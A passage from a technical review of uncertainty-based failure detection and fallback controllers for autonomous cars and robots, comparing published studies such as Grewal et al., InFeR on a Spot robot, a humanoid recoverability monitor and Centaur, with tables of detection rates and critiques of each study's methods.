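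*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) separates novelty from failure more clearly. It tested whether uncertainty predicts that a simulated car will leave the road. Of the 265 failures in the test set, some occurred in snow, fog, rain or darkness, which the network had not seen in training. Others occurred in ordinary sunshine with a deliberately faulty network driving.

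The table shows the share of failures detected, averaged over warnings given one, two and three seconds ahead. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The dropout score is the spread of one network's outputs over several passes, each with different parts of the network switched off.

| Score | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network, sunshine | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
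| Autoencoder error | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 17.7 ms |

The autoencoder detected almost all failures in extreme weather but only slightly more than half of those in sunshine. It measures only how unusual an image looks, and sunny roads look familiar even when the network fails on them.

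Dropout and the ensembles detected most of both kinds, but this may not be because the faulty networks were uncertain. Grewal and colleagues used recordings from earlier simulations, so the networks that produced the uncertainty scores were apparently not the ones driving. The scoring networks may have reacted to the car's odd position shortly before it left the road. Grewal and colleagues also report each method at its best threshold on the test data, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

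Dropout used a single network but needed 32 passes through it, and took over five times as long as an ensemble of five networks. It also gave many more false alarms. The single-pass methods in earlier sections would avoid the long runtime, but the study does not include them.

### How early the alarm comes

Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a three-second warning is enough to avoid failures in their simulator at 30 miles per hour, a speed at which a car covers about 40 metres in that time. All the methods did worse three seconds ahead than one second ahead. The ensemble of five detected every failure one second before the car left the road, but 84% of them three seconds before. Detection fell from 98% to 83% with dropout, and from 94% to 64% with the autoencoder. In milder weather, the ensemble of five detected only 70% of failures at three seconds.

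None of these runs included a fallback, so the study doesn't show how many of the warnings would have kept the car on the road. A driver who isn't watching the road may also need more than three seconds to take over.

The threshold affects when the alarm is raised as much as the score does. In the simulated nut task, STAC's average detection time with a constant threshold was 352 steps, while successful runs took only 151 steps on average. When Xu and colleagues used a threshold that varied over time, the average detection time fell to 119 steps and one measure of accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76. But in a task where the robot moved a can, with the camera shifted, the varying threshold reduced detection time from 386 to 208 steps and lowered accuracy from 0.26 to 0.05.

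Computing the score also takes time. STAC sampled 256 plans at each step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO, so Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the hardware trials.

### A robot that backs away and asks for help

*Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes* (Yildirim and Ugur, 2022) uses RND to switch controllers on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. RND scores the positions of the goal and the people nearby. When the score is high, a hand-written controller takes over until the situation is familiar again.

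Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, closed the loop on a real robot. Their score comes from the navigation policy itself, which they retrained so that its encoder turns each image into a Gaussian distribution with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ. Training rewards the policy for reproducing the human driver's actions and penalizes the distribution's divergence from a standard Gaussian:

½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²).

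At run time, the same quantity is the novelty score. If every σᵢ is 1, it equals half the squared distance from a fixed centre, much as in Deep SVDD. The policy can't map every image to the centre, because then it couldn't choose the right actions. But the penalty still encourages feature collapse for images whose differences did not affect the driver's actions.

The retrained policy was about as good at ordinary navigation as the original. Both policies succeeded 90% of the time on one of two tasks, while on the other the retrained policy succeeded 80% of the time and the original 90%.

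When the score passes its threshold, the system finds the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. If the unfamiliar region is on the robot's left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise, the robot retraces its recent movements. If several attempts fail, it stops and calls for help.

Wang and colleagues ran 20 trials for each kind of failure on a four-legged Spot robot. They started each failure after about eight seconds of normal driving. The last column gives results for a version that used the same score but chose its recovery movements at random. For a blacked-out camera or a dead end, the correct response was to call for help.

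| Failure | Detected (of 20) | Handled | Handled with random movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blacked out | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Blocked path with a way out | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Moving obstacle close by | 18 | 17 | 11 |

Both versions detected 78 of the 80 failures, but the informed version handled 71 and the random version 57. The difference comes entirely from what the robot did after the alarm. The detection results are good evidence that a single policy network can provide a useful alarm on a real robot, at least for failures as visible as these. With only 20 trials per type of failure, however, even detecting all 20 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%.

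The fallback has a weakness when the camera fails. The robot first tries to recover by moving, so it didn't call for help until five seconds after the alarm, or ten seconds with a second navigation policy. A robot that can't see should usually stop at once, since somebody may have stepped behind it.

Wang and colleagues chose failures that were absent from the 30 hours of training drives, so novelty and failure coincided by design. They report no false-alarm rate for the live trials. On 180 recorded drives, half of them normal, their score separated failures from normal driving better than RND, a density model and an autoencoder like Richter and Roy's. The autoencoder performed poorly on blocked paths with few visual features, perhaps because a plain door or wall is easy to reconstruct. In a longer demonstration, the robot completed a 300-metre route through a building and a park without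 human help, recovering from three problems along the way.

### Predicting whether the fallback will work

The usual gate estimates whether the current controller is in trouble. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, instead estimate whether the fallback could still save the robot. Their fallback is a policy that tries to bring a humanoid to a stable standing position. Let g(x) be a number that is zero or below when the robot is upright and still, and positive otherwise. The monitor learns

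V(x) = E[the lowest value of g over the next three seconds],

assuming that the balancing policy takes over in state x. If g is simply 0 for a stable robot and 1 for any other, V is the probability that the balancing policy fails. Because V doesn't depend on the task the robot was doing, the same monitor can serve many task policies.

A network can wrongly predict a good recovery from a state unlike its training data. Feng and colleagues therefore add an uncertainty score σ, and the robot switches to the balancing policy if either V or σ is too high. By default, σ is the difference between the value network and a second network trained to copy it, with a fixed random function added so that their outputs differ on unfamiliar states. In three small test systems, this score worked about as well as or better than an ensemble of three value networks and took less computation.

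They also use σ to collect training data. In simulation, an exploring policy pushes the robot towards uncertain states while avoiding those that the monitor confidently classifies as unrecoverable. The balancing policy then starts from these states, and the monitor learns from the results. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states after hard pushes that V correctly identified rose from 67% to 89%. Treating uncertain states as unrecoverable is more cautious but lowers this share to 82%.

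The closed-loop tests used a simulated humanoid, with 4,096 trials per setting. The degraded walking policy had very noisy sensors that sometimes cut out.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.15 s | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
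| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor predicted every fall of the healthy walker, but at the hardest setting, switching to the balancing policy prevented only about a quarter of them. At least two-fifths of the switches at that setting happened in trials where the robot would probably have stayed up without help.

Under the hardest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of failure. This is too short for a person to respond. The robot could not use the time to regain its balance either, because a confident prediction means that the balancing policy will probably fail. It could only use the time to fall in a less damaging way.

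With the degraded policy, the monitor prevented over half of the falls but intervened in almost every trial, so the robot would get little work done. The results also do not show how much the uncertainty score contributed, because they do not separate switches caused by V from those caused by σ. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the monitor on a real G1 humanoid but give no fall or false-alarm rates for it, so the figures, like those from the ANYmal penalty sweep, depend on how well the simulator matches a real robot.

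### A fallback that barely moves

A fallback can also be so cautious that it defeats the purpose of the trip. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tested a fallback for a driving planner that scores 8,192 possible paths and follows the best. When the planner was uncertain, the system replaced the planner's choice with the most similar of 20 paths that had good average scores across many scenes.

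The researchers tried four uncertainty measures, all computed from a single planner's scores. They favour cluster entropy, which divides 100 candidate paths into five directions and calculates each direction's share pₖ of the total score. The uncertainty is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is high when several directions score about equally. None of the four methods measures distance from the training data. Neither this study nor the one by Grewal and colleagues tests a GP head, SNGP or feature density, so both are only indirect evidence about how those methods would work on the road.

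The planner alone had an overall driving score of 90.3. With the fallback, the score fell to between 63.1 and 65.9, whichever measure triggered it. Safety improved slightly, with the share of plans free of at-fault collisions rising from 98.4% to at least 99.1%, but the score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to between 8.2 and 13.2. The overall score is fairly high even for a car that hardly moves, since a plan with no progress and perfect marks for everything else scores 58.

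These figures probably describe a fallback that was in use most of the time. In a separate test, cluster entropy detected 62.8% of the planner's complete failures, with an accuracy of 73.6%. Since 15.6% of the scenes were failures, it must have flagged about 30% of scenes, about two-thirds of them wrongly. If the fallback had replaced the plan only in those scenes, average progress could not have fallen below 56. The result is good evidence against handing over constantly to a nearly stationary plan, but it doesn't show that handing over less often to a better fallback would lower the score.

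The test may also make the fallback look safer than it is. It scores each plan on its own, without letting other cars react, and counts only collisions that are the planner's fault. A car that almost stops in fast traffic could be hit from behind without losing points for a collision.

Sima and colleagues propose adjusting the planner's weights during the drive to reduce its cluster entropy, instead of handing control to a driver. This raised the driving score to 92.6, close to the 94.8 of human drivers, and kept progress at 85.9. But the adjustment makes the planner more confident whether or not it is right, so its entropy afterwards would be a less reliable sign of when to call a driver. The adjustment also can't correct a planner that is confidently wrong from the start. In one example, the planner strongly preferred a poor path, and the adjustment did not change its choice.
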